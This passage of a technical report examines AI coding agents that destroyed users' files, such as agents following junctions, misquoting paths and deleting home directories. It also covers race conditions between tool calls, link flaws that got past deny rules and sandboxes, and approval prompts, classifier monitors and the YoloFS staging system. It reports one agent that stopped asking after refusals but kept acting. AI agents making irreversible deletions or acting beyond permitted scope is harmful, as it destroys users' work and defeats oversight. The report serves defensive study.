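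The old copy contained 614 junctions that pointed to folders elsewhere. According to the developer's analysis, the script followed these junctions into the live project and deleted files there, leaving the junctions themselves in place. Its log recorded 55,550 deletions. Only 7,332 of those files belonged to the old copy, so 87% of the deleted files were outside the folder the script was supposed to clear.

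The damage extended to the folder where Git keeps the project's history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy on a remote server. The agent recognized what had happened. It addressed the developer by name and wrote, in Antipov's Russian version, "stop and read" and "I broke something". By then the script had finished. It had gone through more than 500 files a second, which left little chance to step in.

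The mistake was to assume that everything a program could reach under the mirror's folder was part of the mirror. A safe script removes each junction without following it, as Python's repaired function for deleting a directory tree does. Counting the files first might not have exposed the mistake, because a counting program that also followed the junctions would have included the live files in its total.

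Antipov points out that Claude Code's built-in sandbox runs on Windows only inside WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux programs. Even a working sandbox might not have saved the files, since an agent that maintains a project normally has permission to change its files.

The figures for the scale of this loss come from the developer, and nobody has independently confirmed them. The mechanism is credible, though, because the one accident involving links in the collection by Zhong and colleagues is very similar. Claude Code was removing extra working copies of a project when it followed junctions out of them and permanently deleted folders from the user's Windows profile.

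### Quotation marks and a missing drive

In another of the 290 reports, a Cursor agent tried to delete a folder and wiped more than 350 GB from the user's D: drive. The command's quotation marks were faulty, so the delete program received a different target than the agent intended. The user had turned on Cursor's protections against deleting files and against touching files outside the project, but neither prevented the loss, because the deletion went through the shell.

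Zhong and colleagues class this as incorrect tool use because the agent had understood the task. It wrongly assumed that the quotation marks would keep the folder's path in one piece until it reached the delete program. That assumption is especially risky on Windows, where one shell may pass a command to another with different quoting rules. According to a separate report, such a chain caused a Codex agent to delete a whole workspace instead of one folder in it. A delete tool that bypasses the shell removes the problem, and it could also block any attempt to delete the top of a drive.

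The Antigravity accident seems to have had a similar cause. The user, whom Slashdot names as Tassos, asked the agent to clear a project's cache, but it mishandled quotation marks and deleted the contents of the D: drive. Tassos was using a mode that lets the agent run commands without asking. He couldn't recover the files, but he had backed up most of them on another drive. The agent apologized, and Windows Central used its words as a headline, *This is a critical failure on my part*. Tassos accepted part of the blame and blamed the designers for the rest, because the system had "zero guardrails against obviously dangerous commands".

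The technology site Notebookcheck describes a script, written by a GPT model, that was meant to remove Python's temporary cache folders. Because of one misplaced backslash, it silently erased the entire drive.

### A tilde and other names for home

A GitHub issue from 28 November 2025 shows how the tilde accident can begin. By Docker's account, Claude Code had earlier created a folder named with a single tilde by mistake. When the agent tried to remove the folder through the shell without quoting its name, it deleted the user's home directory instead. The agent was right that a folder with that name existed, but an unquoted tilde in a shell command refers to the home directory.

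In a similar case from around the same time, Claude Code deleted most of the files on a user's Mac. Its deletion command listed three project folders and then the home directory itself. Unlike in the first case, no folder named with a tilde was involved, and it isn't clear why the model added the home directory. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's diagnosis, made when the user later gave it the log. Claude could identify the fault from the command's text alone, and that text had existed before the command ran.

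Newer models have had similar accidents since the study ended. In July 2026, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI explained a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6 had deleted files through Codex. He said most occurred when users had given Codex full access without a sandbox or automatic review (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). The model tried to make HOME, the variable that holds the path of the user's home directory, refer to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home directory by mistake. This could happen if, for example, the new value applied to only one command. HOME would then refer to the user's home directory again by the time the agent used it to delete the temporary folder.

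According to a passage quoted on Slashdot (2026), such incidents happen "extremely rarely". A commenter objected that two users had described large losses within days of each other. Neither the passage nor the commenter gave a rate. In a product with millions of users, an accident can be very rare per session and still happen every week.

In August 2026, an agent running on Claude Opus 5 mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it to undo an earlier error, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*. Another developer lost a 700 GB home directory while testing safeguards against deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the loss to a variable collision, in which one name is used for two different values. A rule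 against deleting the home directory would probably have stopped all five of these accidents, as long as the harness applied it to the path that reached the delete program rather than to the text the agent wrote.

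## Does the delay between an agent's steps create races of its own?

Most of the accidents described so far would have happened even if nothing else on the machine had changed while the agent worked. But people and other programs do change files during that time. A check-to-use race in an ordinary program requires a change between two system calls, but agents are slower, so the change can come while the model is working out its next step.

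### Why the interval is so long

*TOCTTOU Vulnerabilities in UNIX-Style File Systems* (Wei and Pu, 2005) puts the usual interval between a check and the action that relies on it "on the order of milliseconds". AI agents can take seconds. In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026), an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 took an average of 6.51 seconds from screenshot to click over ten desktop tasks, with a range of 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives 5 to 15 seconds for one step of reasoning by a web-browsing agent. Agents that only call tools can be quicker, but *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) reports an average of 1.70 seconds between two dependent tool calls with GPT-4o, which is still hundreds of times longer than a few milliseconds.

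The model takes up nearly all of this time, processing the transcript and then generating its reasoning and the next tool call. The harness can't keep everything else from changing while it waits. Jiang and colleagues point out that browsers give an outside program no general way to freeze a page. There is also no general way to freeze a folder that Ana, her editor and a build job all share.

Approval by a person or a second model adds to the delay. In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) studied approvals in five simulated systems, including a sensor network and a job scheduler, with no attacker present. They retested actions eight simulator steps after finding them acceptable, and between 3.4% and 24.7% had become unacceptable, depending on the system. A step doesn't correspond to a fixed time, so these figures can't be converted into a rate per second.

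### The old copy stays in the transcript

Outdated text in the transcript can lead an agent to give a wrong answer. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) gives the example of a shop whose settings file offers free shipping on orders of 100 or more. After an agent reads the file, someone lowers the threshold to 50. The agent then says that an order of 60 doesn't qualify.

Liu and colleagues built 40 question-answering tasks to test how often models recover from this. In each task, the agent first reads a file containing a false statement. The test program corrects the file as soon as the text is in the transcript, and the agent can reread the file before answering. With no sign that anything had changed, Claude Sonnet 5 gave the right answer in 20 tasks, GLM 5.2 in 15 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 24. All three answered all 40 correctly when the files were right from the start.

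A short alert that the file had been modified raised the scores only to 26, 23 and 31. In the GLM runs, the agent was right in 17 of the 18 cases where it read a file again after the alert, and in only 6 of the other 22. Liu and colleagues' system, Concord, replaces the outdated text in the transcript, or removes it and makes the agent read the file again. With Concord, all three models answered every question correctly. The version they tested detects only changes made through the harness's editing tool, so it would miss a change that Ana saved from her editor. It also doesn't correct plans or summaries that the model has already based on the old text.

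Some harnesses instead block the action that would do damage. The terminal agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) rejects an edit if the file has changed since the agent last read it.

*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) found that models are poor at judging for themselves when an observation is too old to trust. The study compared the choices of 18 models with people's answers about whether an assistant should look something up again after a given delay. On a scale where guessing scores 50%, the best model scored just over 55% without timestamps, and none exceeded 65% with them. Timestamps made most models look things up more often, even when people thought it unnecessary. Further training on such examples produced large gains in the smaller models that received it. All the models tested were from 2025 or earlier,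 and newer ones may do better.

### A benchmark for races between tool calls

Researchers have only recently begun to study these races in agents. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, surveyed 39 papers and found two about them, one by Lilienthal and Hong and one by Jiang and colleagues. Rashidi traces the races to a more general fault, in which a system checks something once and trusts it from then on.

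Lilienthal and Hong started from AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in simulated banking, Slack, travel and office software. They removed the tasks designed for prompt injection and those that need only one tool call, which left 66. They then labelled each task by hand, counting it as open to a race if one tool call read something and a later call relied on it staying the same. Of the 66 tasks, 56 met this definition.

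The definition is broad, because most useful work involves reading something and then acting on it. Lilienthal and Hong also didn't measure harm. They counted the plans that a change could disrupt and timed the interval between reading and acting, but they didn't change the data during a task to see what went wrong.

They tested three defences with GPT-4o as the agent's model:

- **Prompt rewriting.** A model rewords the user's request so that it no longer asks for a check followed by an action. For example, "check whether the file exists, then open it" becomes a request to open the file only if it exists at that moment. This reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. (The agent's own plans differed slightly from the reference solutions, hence 55 instead of 56.)
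- **Automatic detection.** GPT-4o reads the descriptions of all the tools and marks the pairs that could form a race. A monitor then watches for those pairs as the agent works. It caught 25% of the vulnerable cases in the reference solutions but only 14% in the agent's real plans.
- **Joining tools.** When the monitor finds a marked pair, it replaces the two calls with a single tool that does both. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average interval from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

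Lilienthal and Hong suggest that rewriting did little because the tasks were so explicit that they left few other ways to plan. Rewriting also doesn't give the agent new tools, so if it has one tool for looking up a file and another for deleting it, a request to do both at once still takes two calls. The monitor did poorly because it had only the tool descriptions, while the people labelling the tasks also knew what the user wanted and what the agent planned.

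With all three defences together, the share of runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%.

### How 55 of 66 plans became 12% of runs

Fifty-five of 66 is 83%, yet only 12% of runs were affected before the defences were in place. Lilienthal and Hong don't explain the difference, but the 12% may count only the vulnerable plans that the monitor caught. It caught 14% of them, which is about 8 of the 55, and 8 of 66 runs is 12%.

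The 12% is therefore probably the share of runs in which the monitor raised an alarm. If so, the fall to 8% means about five alarms instead of eight, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The alarm rate would also leave out most races, because the monitor misses them. The hand-labelled count, which fell from 55 to 53, is a better guide to how many plans remained vulnerable.

### Are joined tools atomic?

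Lilienthal and Hong describe the joined tools as atomic, but 0.07 seconds still pass between the check and the change. To remove that gap, the service that holds the data would have to do both as one operation.

Their published logs show another problem. In one task, the user asks the agent to find the Slack channel where Alice asked about a coffee mug and reply there. The agent lists the channels, reads the messages in four of them, chooses one and writes the reply. The monitor doesn't recognize a marked pair, "list channels" and "send message", until the agent is about to send the reply, and it then substitutes the joined tool.

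By then the agent has picked the channel and written the message. Listing the channels again can't change either choice, and the joined tool doesn't reread Alice's question. If she had deleted it while the model was writing, the reply would still have gone out. The model took about 0.8 seconds on that step, so the 0.07 seconds appears to measure the time inside the joined tool, and the information the agent relied on was considerably older.

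Joining the two steps works best when no judgement is needed between them, as in "delete this file if it is empty". If the model has to read the file to decide what to do, it must reason between the read and the action, which brings back the long delay.

### How many chance changes fall in the interval?

Suppose a file changes at random moments, once a minute on average. The chance of at least one change within *t* seconds is

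1 − e^(−*t*/60)

This gives about 28 in 1,000 actions for 1.70 seconds and about 1.2 in 1,000 for 0.07 seconds. Over a session of 200 such actions, an agent with separate tools would act on outdated information five or six times. If joined tools did reread what the agent relied on, only about one session in five would include at least one action based on outdated information.

Most files change far less often than once a minute, so the table also gives the result for a file that changes once an hour.

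| Time between reading and acting | Stale actions per 1,000, one change a minute | Stale actions per 1,000, one change an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 seconds (joined tools) | 1.2 | 0.02 |
| 1.70 seconds (separate tool calls) | 28 | 0.5 |
| 6.51 seconds (screenshot to click) | 103 | 1.8 |
| 10 minutes (a file read much earlier in the session) | Nearly all | 154 |

The last row may matter most for coding agents. An agent that read a settings file ten minutes ago has about a 15% chance of having an out-of-date copy, even if the file changes only once an hour. Shortening the time between two consecutive calls doesn't reduce that chance unless one of them rereads the file.

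These figures don't apply to deliberate changes, because a person who wants to mislead the agent can wait to change the file until the agent has read it. The timing of some harmless changes isn't random either. If Ana starts two agents on the same bug in her program, they will probably edit the same files within the same few minutes.

### Pages that change before the click

Web pages change on their own more often than most files do. Jiang and colleagues begin with the example of the Forbes home page, where an advertisement can load a moment after the article and cover part of it. A person would notice the advertisement and avoid it, but an agent that chose its target before the advertisement loaded may click on it.

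The study tested ten open-source agents on 14 cases. Nine cases used custom-built pages that changed on a schedule, and the other five used real sites, including eBay, Amazon and Google Sheets. The cases covered three kinds of change.

| Kind of change | Example | Agents that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | A subscription box appears over the link to an article | 7 of 10 |
| Data | A ticket rises from $500 to $700 after the agent decides to buy, although the user's limit is $600 | 10 of 10 |
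| Expiry | A one-time login code runs out before the agent submits it | 10 of 10 |

Seven of the agents failed all 14 cases. The other three failed nine but avoided the layout errors, because they refer to a button by its identity in the page's code instead of its position on the screen. If the button moves, the click still reaches it, and if it disappears, the click usually fails. But the page's contents can change, just as a file's contents can change while a program holds a handle to it. In the ticket example, the agent presses the button it intended to, but the price has changed since it last looked.

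The results show how agents behave when a page changes at a bad moment, but not how often that happens in normal browsing. In two of the real cases, the agent had to report the current price of Apple shares or Bitcoin, and its answer counted as wrong if the page had updated since the agent looked. That standard is very strict, because any report of a live price is slightly old by the time someone reads it.

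### A check just before each action

Jiang and colleagues' defence uses two built-in browser features to watch the page while the model is reasoning. One records elements appearing or disappearing, changes to text, and changes to attributes that affect what an element does, such as whether a button is disabled or where a link leads. The other records changes in the size of visible elements. Cosmetic changes, such as a new background colour, are not supposed to raise an alarm.

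Just before the agent acts, the program checks these records. If they are empty, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the program cancels it and notifies the user that the page has changed.

They added this check to a sample agent from OpenAI and ran each case ten times. The share of cases in which the fault occurred fell from 100% to 0%, and the check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step. A warning in the prompt to be careful about page updates made no difference.

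The zero means that the check detected every change in the test, but the agent didn't necessarily complete the tasks, since a one-time code still expires if the program cancels its submission. Jiang and colleagues also acknowledge that many sites constantly refresh advertisements and other parts of the page, so the check can interrupt the agent unnecessarily.

About 0.13 seconds still pass between the check and the action, because browsers have no single operation that checks a page and clicks on it. Browsers may also report a change slightly after it happens. The interval is about 77 times shorter than ten seconds of reasoning.

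Jiang and colleagues tested whether a change could still fall within this window by running timed trials with an agent that reasoned for 10 to 15 seconds. The fault occurred in 2 of 1,000 trials when the page changed at a fixed moment in that range, and in 3 of 1,000 when it changed at a random moment. These rates are about a tenth of the maximum their simplified model predicts, which is 0.13 divided by 5, or 26 in 1,000. They note that real delays don't follow the model exactly.

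Both rates hold only if the page's code cannot predict when the model will finish. Dean and Hu's defence for Unix programs also looked strong when attackers had to rely on lucky timing, but it failed once Borisov and colleagues found ways to synchronize with the program.

### Which changes should stop an action?

A check that stops an agent at every screen change can make it worse at its job. Xu proposed a check that compares the screen before each click with the earlier screenshot, and reported no false alarms in tests. Su, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch*, tried their own version on 49 web tasks with constantly changing pages. The success rate fell from 39.5% to 33.3% with the larger of two models and from 34.7% to 32.0% with the smaller. Su and colleagues attribute this mostly to harmless refreshes, which a pixel comparison can't distinguish from changes that matter.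 The drops are not much larger than the variation between runs, but they occurred with both models.

Su and colleagues' alternative, NightWatch, uses a small second model to watch the screen and answer set questions, such as whether a dialog has appeared or whether the button the agent wants is still there. Depending on the answers, the harness can interrupt the main model's reasoning or cancel a click. On 100 ordinary desktop tasks, 17.4% of the larger model's steps were stale without NightWatch and 8.3% with it. (A step counts as stale if the action suited the screen the model saw but no longer suited the screen when it was carried out.)

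Success on those tasks rose only slightly, from 66.3% to 68.0%, so many of the stale actions probably did no lasting harm. On the changing web pages, success rose to 44.2% with the larger model and stayed the same with the smaller one. NightWatch can't help when a page changes faster than the model can reason, because each new attempt is out of date before it finishes.

The same question arises for stored data. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent about to put a new data snapshot into service. The action is still safe if someone updates an audit field in the meantime, but not if the snapshot fails validation. Both events change the record's version number. In the paper's database tests, checking that number blocked 80% of the actions that were still safe after harmless changes.

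They also tested a separate check just before the write, and forced a change between the two. Unsafe writes made up 45.5% of the total, the same as with no check. When the database checked the action's safety conditions as part of the write itself, changes covered by those conditions caused no unsafe writes.

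## Why have agents' checks and approval prompts named the wrong file?

A check can also fail when nothing changes between the check and the action. If a harness checks the name in a request and the kernel then follows a link, the action affects a different file from the one checked. An approval prompt built from the request can mislead the user in the same way, because it shows the name the agent wrote, which may not be the file that will change.

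### Three repaired faults

The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) has published advisories on several faults of this kind in coding agents. The makers have fixed all three described below.

Claude Code lets users write deny rules that forbid the agent from opening particular files. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-25724 Detail* (2026), versions before 2.1.7 didn't strictly enforce a deny rule when the agent reached the forbidden file through a symbolic link. The harness relied on requests for the file using the name in the rule. Version 2.1.7 enforces the rule for links too.

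NVD's *CVE-2026-39861 Detail* describes a flaw in how two parts of Claude Code worked together. A sandbox kept commands from writing outside the project. The harness's own file tools ran outside the sandbox and treated any path inside the project as leading to a file inside it. Neither part could write outside the project on its own, but a sandboxed command could make a path inside the project lead outside it, and the file tools could then write there. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.64.

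Cursor resolved each path before writing, to confirm that the target was inside the project. When it couldn't resolve a path, it wrote to the original path without asking, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-50549 Detail*. Cursor was treating a failed check as a passed one, which it fixed in version 3.0.

GitHub supplied the severity scores for all three advisories. The deny-rule fault, which let an agent read a forbidden file, scored 2.3 out of 10. The fault in the two components scored 7.7. Cursor's scored 9.3 because it let an attacker-controlled agent write anywhere the user could. So a mistake about a link can be minor or critical, depending on what the program does with the file.

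Each tool that opens files in its own way needs its own correct permission check, so fixing one tool doesn't fix the others. Anthropic's *Changelog* for version 2.1.251, a much later release, lists a fix for two search tools that had not applied deny rules to files behind a linked search path. It also lists a tool that could read a file before the permission check had run.

### Refusing when the target is unknown

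Cursor's fault suggests that any check must refuse an action when it can't establish the target. A check has three possible results: the target is inside the permitted area, it is outside, or its location is unknown. If the program has only two branches, "allowed" and "not allowed", the programmer has to put the unknown cases in one of them, and may do so without noticing.

If a check allows an action whenever it can't resolve the path, someone who controls the contents of a folder can often get past it by causing that failure on purpose. Most of these failures are harmless, so it is tempting to allow them, but the check is there to catch the harmful ones.

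A harness can apply the rule to new files, which have no target to resolve yet, by treating the folder and the file name separately. Suppose an agent wants to create summary.txt in Ana's reports folder. The harness resolves reports, which must already exist, and refuses if it can't. It then keeps a handle to that folder and uses exclusive creation for summary.txt, so the text can only go into a new file in that folder.

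Some refusals will be unnecessary, for example when a network drive is offline for a moment. The agent then gets an error and can try again or ask Ana, which takes a little time but is better than losing a file to a wrong guess. Linux developers made the same choice in openat2, which returns an error when the kernel can't verify the path.

When the harness can't find out where a path leads, refusing is better than asking the user. Ana probably doesn't know either, and a prompt that shows her the unresolved path may lead her to assume it's the target.

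### The dispute over approval prompts

In July 2026 the security company Wiz reported that six coding assistants could show users a link's name when asking them to approve a change, even though the change would be made to the file the link pointed to. According to *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* (Mascellino, 2026), Amazon, Google and Cursor treated this as a vulnerability and fixed it, while Anthropic disputed that it was a vulnerability in Claude Code.

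In a reply quoted by Hyrax (2026), Anthropic wrote that a case where a user confirms a permission prompt in a folder containing a malicious link "falls outside of the Claude Code threat model", the attacks that the product is supposed to resist. Forkast quotes a related point, that users must confirm that they trust a folder before starting a session in it. On this view, a user who has trusted the folder and then approved the edit has made the decision and is responsible for the result.

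This view has some merit. Text editors also follow links without warning the user, and nobody expects an editor's maker to vouch for a folder's contents. Many links are deliberate, like the one from Ana's project to her team's data, and the harness can't determine which ones she wants the agent to use.

Wiz replied that consent needs accurate information. Mascellino reports that in several of the products, the prompt showed only the harmless name even though the agent had resolved the file to a sensitive location, so users couldn't see which file they were approving an edit to.

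A second dispute followed in November. The Korean news article *클로드 코드 VS코드 확장, 승인 창에 심볼릭 링크 목적지 안 보여줘* (송, 2026) covers a researcher's complaint that the approval prompt in Claude Code's Visual Studio Code extension doesn't show where a symbolic link leads. By the researcher's account, Anthropic answered that the prompt was the safeguard and that the details shown in it weren't part of the security control. The researcher objected that if trusting a folder means trusting every link in it, Claude Code has no reason to ask about those links. The researcher also pointed out that a link can arrive after the user has trusted the folder, for instance through a shared repository when an attacker has taken over a colleague's account.

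The prompt could be useless even if Anthropic is right about who is to blame. Suppose Ana made a link a year ago and has forgotten it. Nobody is attacking her, so the threat model doesn't apply, but she would still want to know that the agent is about to change a file outside her project. The harness can usually find this out. So for accidents at least, the case for showing the resolved path is strong whichever side is right about attacks.

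Anthropic has done this on the command line, though accounts differ about when. Anthropic says it shipped a warning about symbolic links in version 2.1.32 on 5 February 2026. Hyrax notes that this was nine days before Wiz submitted its report. Another security company, Adversa AI, published related research in May. It says the command-line version asked for approval but displayed only the link's path. It also says Anthropic rejected its report as out of scope, then quietly strengthened the prompt some weeks later. Both accounts could be true if the February warning covered only some operations.

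In mid-November, 송 reported that the command-line version resolves links before asking for approval, shows the real target and warns when it is outside the trusted folder. The researcher found that version 2.1.322 of the Visual Studio Code extension, which has more than 30 million installations, still showed only the path inside the project. Anthropic had closed that report as "informative" rather than treating it as a vulnerability. When Mascellino wrote in July, Augment and Windsurf, the other two makers on Wiz's list, had acknowledged the problem but not fixed it.

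### What developers say about approving

A more accurate prompt helps only if somebody reads it. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve them by default.

Of the respondents, 32% said that they check the file named in the request. A careful approver should do this, but the check fails when the prompt shows a link's name instead of the file it points to. Such a prompt also misleads the 81% who were more willing to approve when the access had clear bounds, because the link's name makes a change outside the project look as if it stays inside.

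People also become less careful over time. About a third of the 107 said they had, and Salerno and colleagues suspect the true share is higher. One interviewee started out worried about permissions but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Asked about seven kinds of action, 64% said they often approved at least one kind without close review. The share for each kind ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

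Wu and colleagues found little evidence for their expectation that people who review code carefully might also be careful with actions. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Among developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often did this, compared with 43% of those who didn't. This second difference remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. They suggest that some of the developers who knew of problems may instead watch the agent as it works and interrupt it.

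Developers who inspected diffs, which list the lines that a change adds and removes, less often approved destructive commands and three other kinds of sensitive action without checking them closely. Wu and colleagues think a diff may help because it gives people something concrete to check. They advise agent makers to preview which files an action will affect and how, but they leave it to others to test their hypothesis that such previews improve decisions.

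Both surveys relied on volunteers describing their own habits. Wu and colleagues discarded 380 of 583 submissions, most because people had answered implausibly fast. Approving without close review isn't always a mistake, since many requests are familiar and low-risk.

Of the 290 accident reports that Zhong and colleagues examined, 80 involved automatic approval, in which the user had let the agent act without asking, and 31 involved uninformative approval, in which the prompt didn't tell the user enough to judge. A better prompt could have helped directly only with those 31, about 11% of the total. It might help indirectly with some of the others, because people have good reason to turn off prompts they find uninformative.

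### What approvers did in a test

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes. The high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests are probably fine. Users may also reject a plan just because they want something different.

A better measure is how often people catch a request they should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. At one point in each session, the software replaced the text of an approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

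The testers weren't working on their own projects, and people may take more care when their own files are at stake. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more attentive, and the danger was visible in the text. Even the most attentive reader can't spot the danger in a prompt that shows only a link's harmless-looking name, so the 13.6% is probably too optimistic for the faults described here.

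Anthropic used the study to justify replacing most prompts with auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, reviews the agent's actions. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers refused only six that the classifier would have allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, raising the share blocked by about half a percentage point.

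The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% (6 of 116) of those it missed. The commands it missed were apparently harder for people to recognize too. A second approver adds less if it reads the same text and makes the same mistakes as the first.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. A model judged that the agent had done serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users choose their own mode, so one group may have included more people with riskier work. Anthropic sells the product and had an interest in the outcome of all these tests, but the margin in the controlled study is too large to dismiss for that reason.

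According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, terminal and Visual Studio Code sessions now start in auto mode by default, from version 2.1.283 on, so many users will rarely see the disputed prompts. The question of what a prompt should contain remains open, because a classifier that receives only a link's name has no more information about the link's target than Ana does.

Anthropic's improvements to the classifier support this. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, the classifier now receives the current Git status, so it can consider what the command would destroy. Before the agent sends code to a repository, the harness checks whether that repository is public or private. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, ran simulated attacks against the classifier before and after Anthropic strengthened it, mainly by giving it more facts about its surroundings. The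 classifier missed 12% of the attacks before the changes and 7% after. The approver was a model and the attacks were artificial, but the result is some evidence that approvers decide better when they can see what an action would affect.

### What an approval should cover

An approval should be valid once, for one operation on the resolved target in the state the approver saw. Suppose again that old-logs in Ana's project is a link to logs, which holds this year's files, and that the agent asks to delete everything in old-logs. Ana would approve a prompt that only repeated the request, but she would almost certainly refuse one that included the details in the table.

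| Part of the approval | What Ana would see | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| The operation | Delete permanently | Ana allows a program so that the agent can list files, and the agent later uses it to delete them |
| The resolved target | /home/ana/shop/logs, through the link old-logs | Ana believes that she is deleting last year's logs |
| The state | 212 files, the newest from today | A backup job adds more files while the prompt waits, and the deletion takes those too |
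| Single use | This deletion only | The agent empties the folder again next month under the same approval |

Standing permissions often allow more operations than the user intended. In June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own rule allowing certain shell commands. Many of these rules allowed an interpreter, a program that runs whatever code it receives. A user who allows Python so that the agent can run tests also allows the agent to delete files. Auto mode sets such broad rules aside because they would let commands skip the classifier.

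A harness that shows the user the resolved target can still act on a different file if it looks up the name again after approval. Claude Code 2.1.251 fixed file tools that could follow a link that changed after the permission check. The harness has to act on the same file the user saw, for example by opening a handle to it before asking and using that handle afterward.

How much of the state to include is a matter of judgement. If every change cancelled the approval, Ana would have to approve again even after harmless ones, the same problem Zheng and colleagues found with version checks. A reasonable guide is to include whatever the approver relied on. For a deletion, that is the list of files. For an edit, it may be only the passage the agent wants to replace. A deletion that stops halfway leaves a different list, so the agent should ask again before continuing.

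Each approval should work only once because a past approval is weak evidence of what someone wants. Salerno and colleagues warn tool makers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, since people also click "allow" because they are tired or short of time. A harness that treats Ana's twentieth approval as a sign that she doesn't mind deletions may be wrong, because she may have stopped reading the prompts.

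*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) describes a prototype built on the principle that an approval should apply once and to the resolved target. Commey still found several gaps between names and their targets in the prototype.

Such narrow approvals mean more prompts, and after 50 prompts people were already down to catching 5% of dangerous commands. A harness therefore can't ask about everything in this much detail. It could reserve single-use approvals for actions that are hard to undo, and handle the rest with preset limits and review after the action. Salerno and colleagues similarly recommend that prompts tell the user whether an action can be reversed and ask for extra confirmation when it can't.

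For many shell commands, the harness doesn't know beforehand which files will be affected, because a script chooses them as it runs. An accurate approval prompt can then include only the limits that the sandbox will enforce, such as "this command can change files in the reports folder and nowhere else". Approving such a prompt usually permits more than the user has in mind. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace for a change to one project, and the agent changed other projects as well.

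An approval should cover only what the user saw, but a refusal should normally cover every other way of producing the same effect. Another interviewee refused several of an agent's requests, after which the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. If Ana refuses to let the agent delete a folder with one command, she probably doesn't want it to delete the folder with another. But sometimes a user objects only to the method, so Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users choose between rejecting a single action and ruling out the whole approach.

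## Can agents and users see and undo what a command did?

A harness can run a shell command on staged files, which it keeps apart from the real ones until someone accepts the changes. The agent and the user can then look at what the command did instead of predicting from its text which files it will change.

After studying accident reports, Zhong and colleagues built a Linux file system on this principle. They named it YoloFS after "YOLO mode", the popular name for letting an agent act without asking. It works with Claude Code, Copilot and Gemini.

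### How YoloFS stages a command

YoloFS sits between the agent's commands and the ordinary file system. Each command runs with YoloFS as its root directory, so every path it uses goes through YoloFS, including paths outside the project. To the command, the disk looks normal. A session goes as follows:

1. When a command first opens an existing file for writing, YoloFS copies the file to a separate store and sends the changes to the copy. New files go straight into the store. For a deletion, YoloFS only marks the path as empty. The real files stay as they were.
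2. YoloFS keeps a map in memory of the paths that have changed. Later commands see the disk as the map describes it, so the agent can edit a program and then test the edited version.
3. Whenever the map changes, YoloFS adds an entry to a journal. The entry also records what the path led to before.
4. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot by putting a marker in the journal. It then shows the agent which files the command created, changed, deleted or renamed. If a later command writes to a file staged before the marker, YoloFS makes a new copy, so the older version survives.
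5. If the changes look wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot, which YoloFS reconstructs by replaying the journal. The abandoned changes stay in the journal, so the agent can get them back if returning was the mistake.
6. At the end, the user reviews the net change and either commits it to the real files or discards it. The agent can do neither.

Suppose again that old-logs in Ana's project is a link to logs, and the agent deletes everything in old-logs. The kernel follows the link before YoloFS records the deletions, so the review should list this year's files under logs, even if nobody noticed the link beforehand.

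Restoring a snapshot can't undo the reading of a secret, so users can also set rules on paths, for example to deny access to a folder or have YoloFS ask before each access. When a program tries to access a path that requires approval, YoloFS pauses the program and shows the user the path, the operation and the program's name. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS denies access. In the earlier example of a build with a malicious dependency, the build starts without a prompt, and YoloFS asks the user only when something in the build tries to read the private login key.

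### Six operations and their net change

Suppose Ana's project has a folder called reports containing january.txt, february.txt and march.txt. The agent tidies it by running a script with six operations, which follow the pattern of an example by Zhong and colleagues.

| Operation | Journal entry | What the agent would see |
|---|---|---|
| Open january.txt and empty it | january.txt leads to staged file 1 | An empty january.txt |
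| Write new figures to it | None, because the path still leads to staged file 1 | New figures in january.txt |
| Delete february.txt | february.txt leads to nothing | january.txt and march.txt |
| Rename january.txt to february.txt | Staged file 1 moves to february.txt | february.txt with the new figures, and march.txt |
| Create a folder called archive | archive leads to staged folder 2 | An empty archive beside reports |
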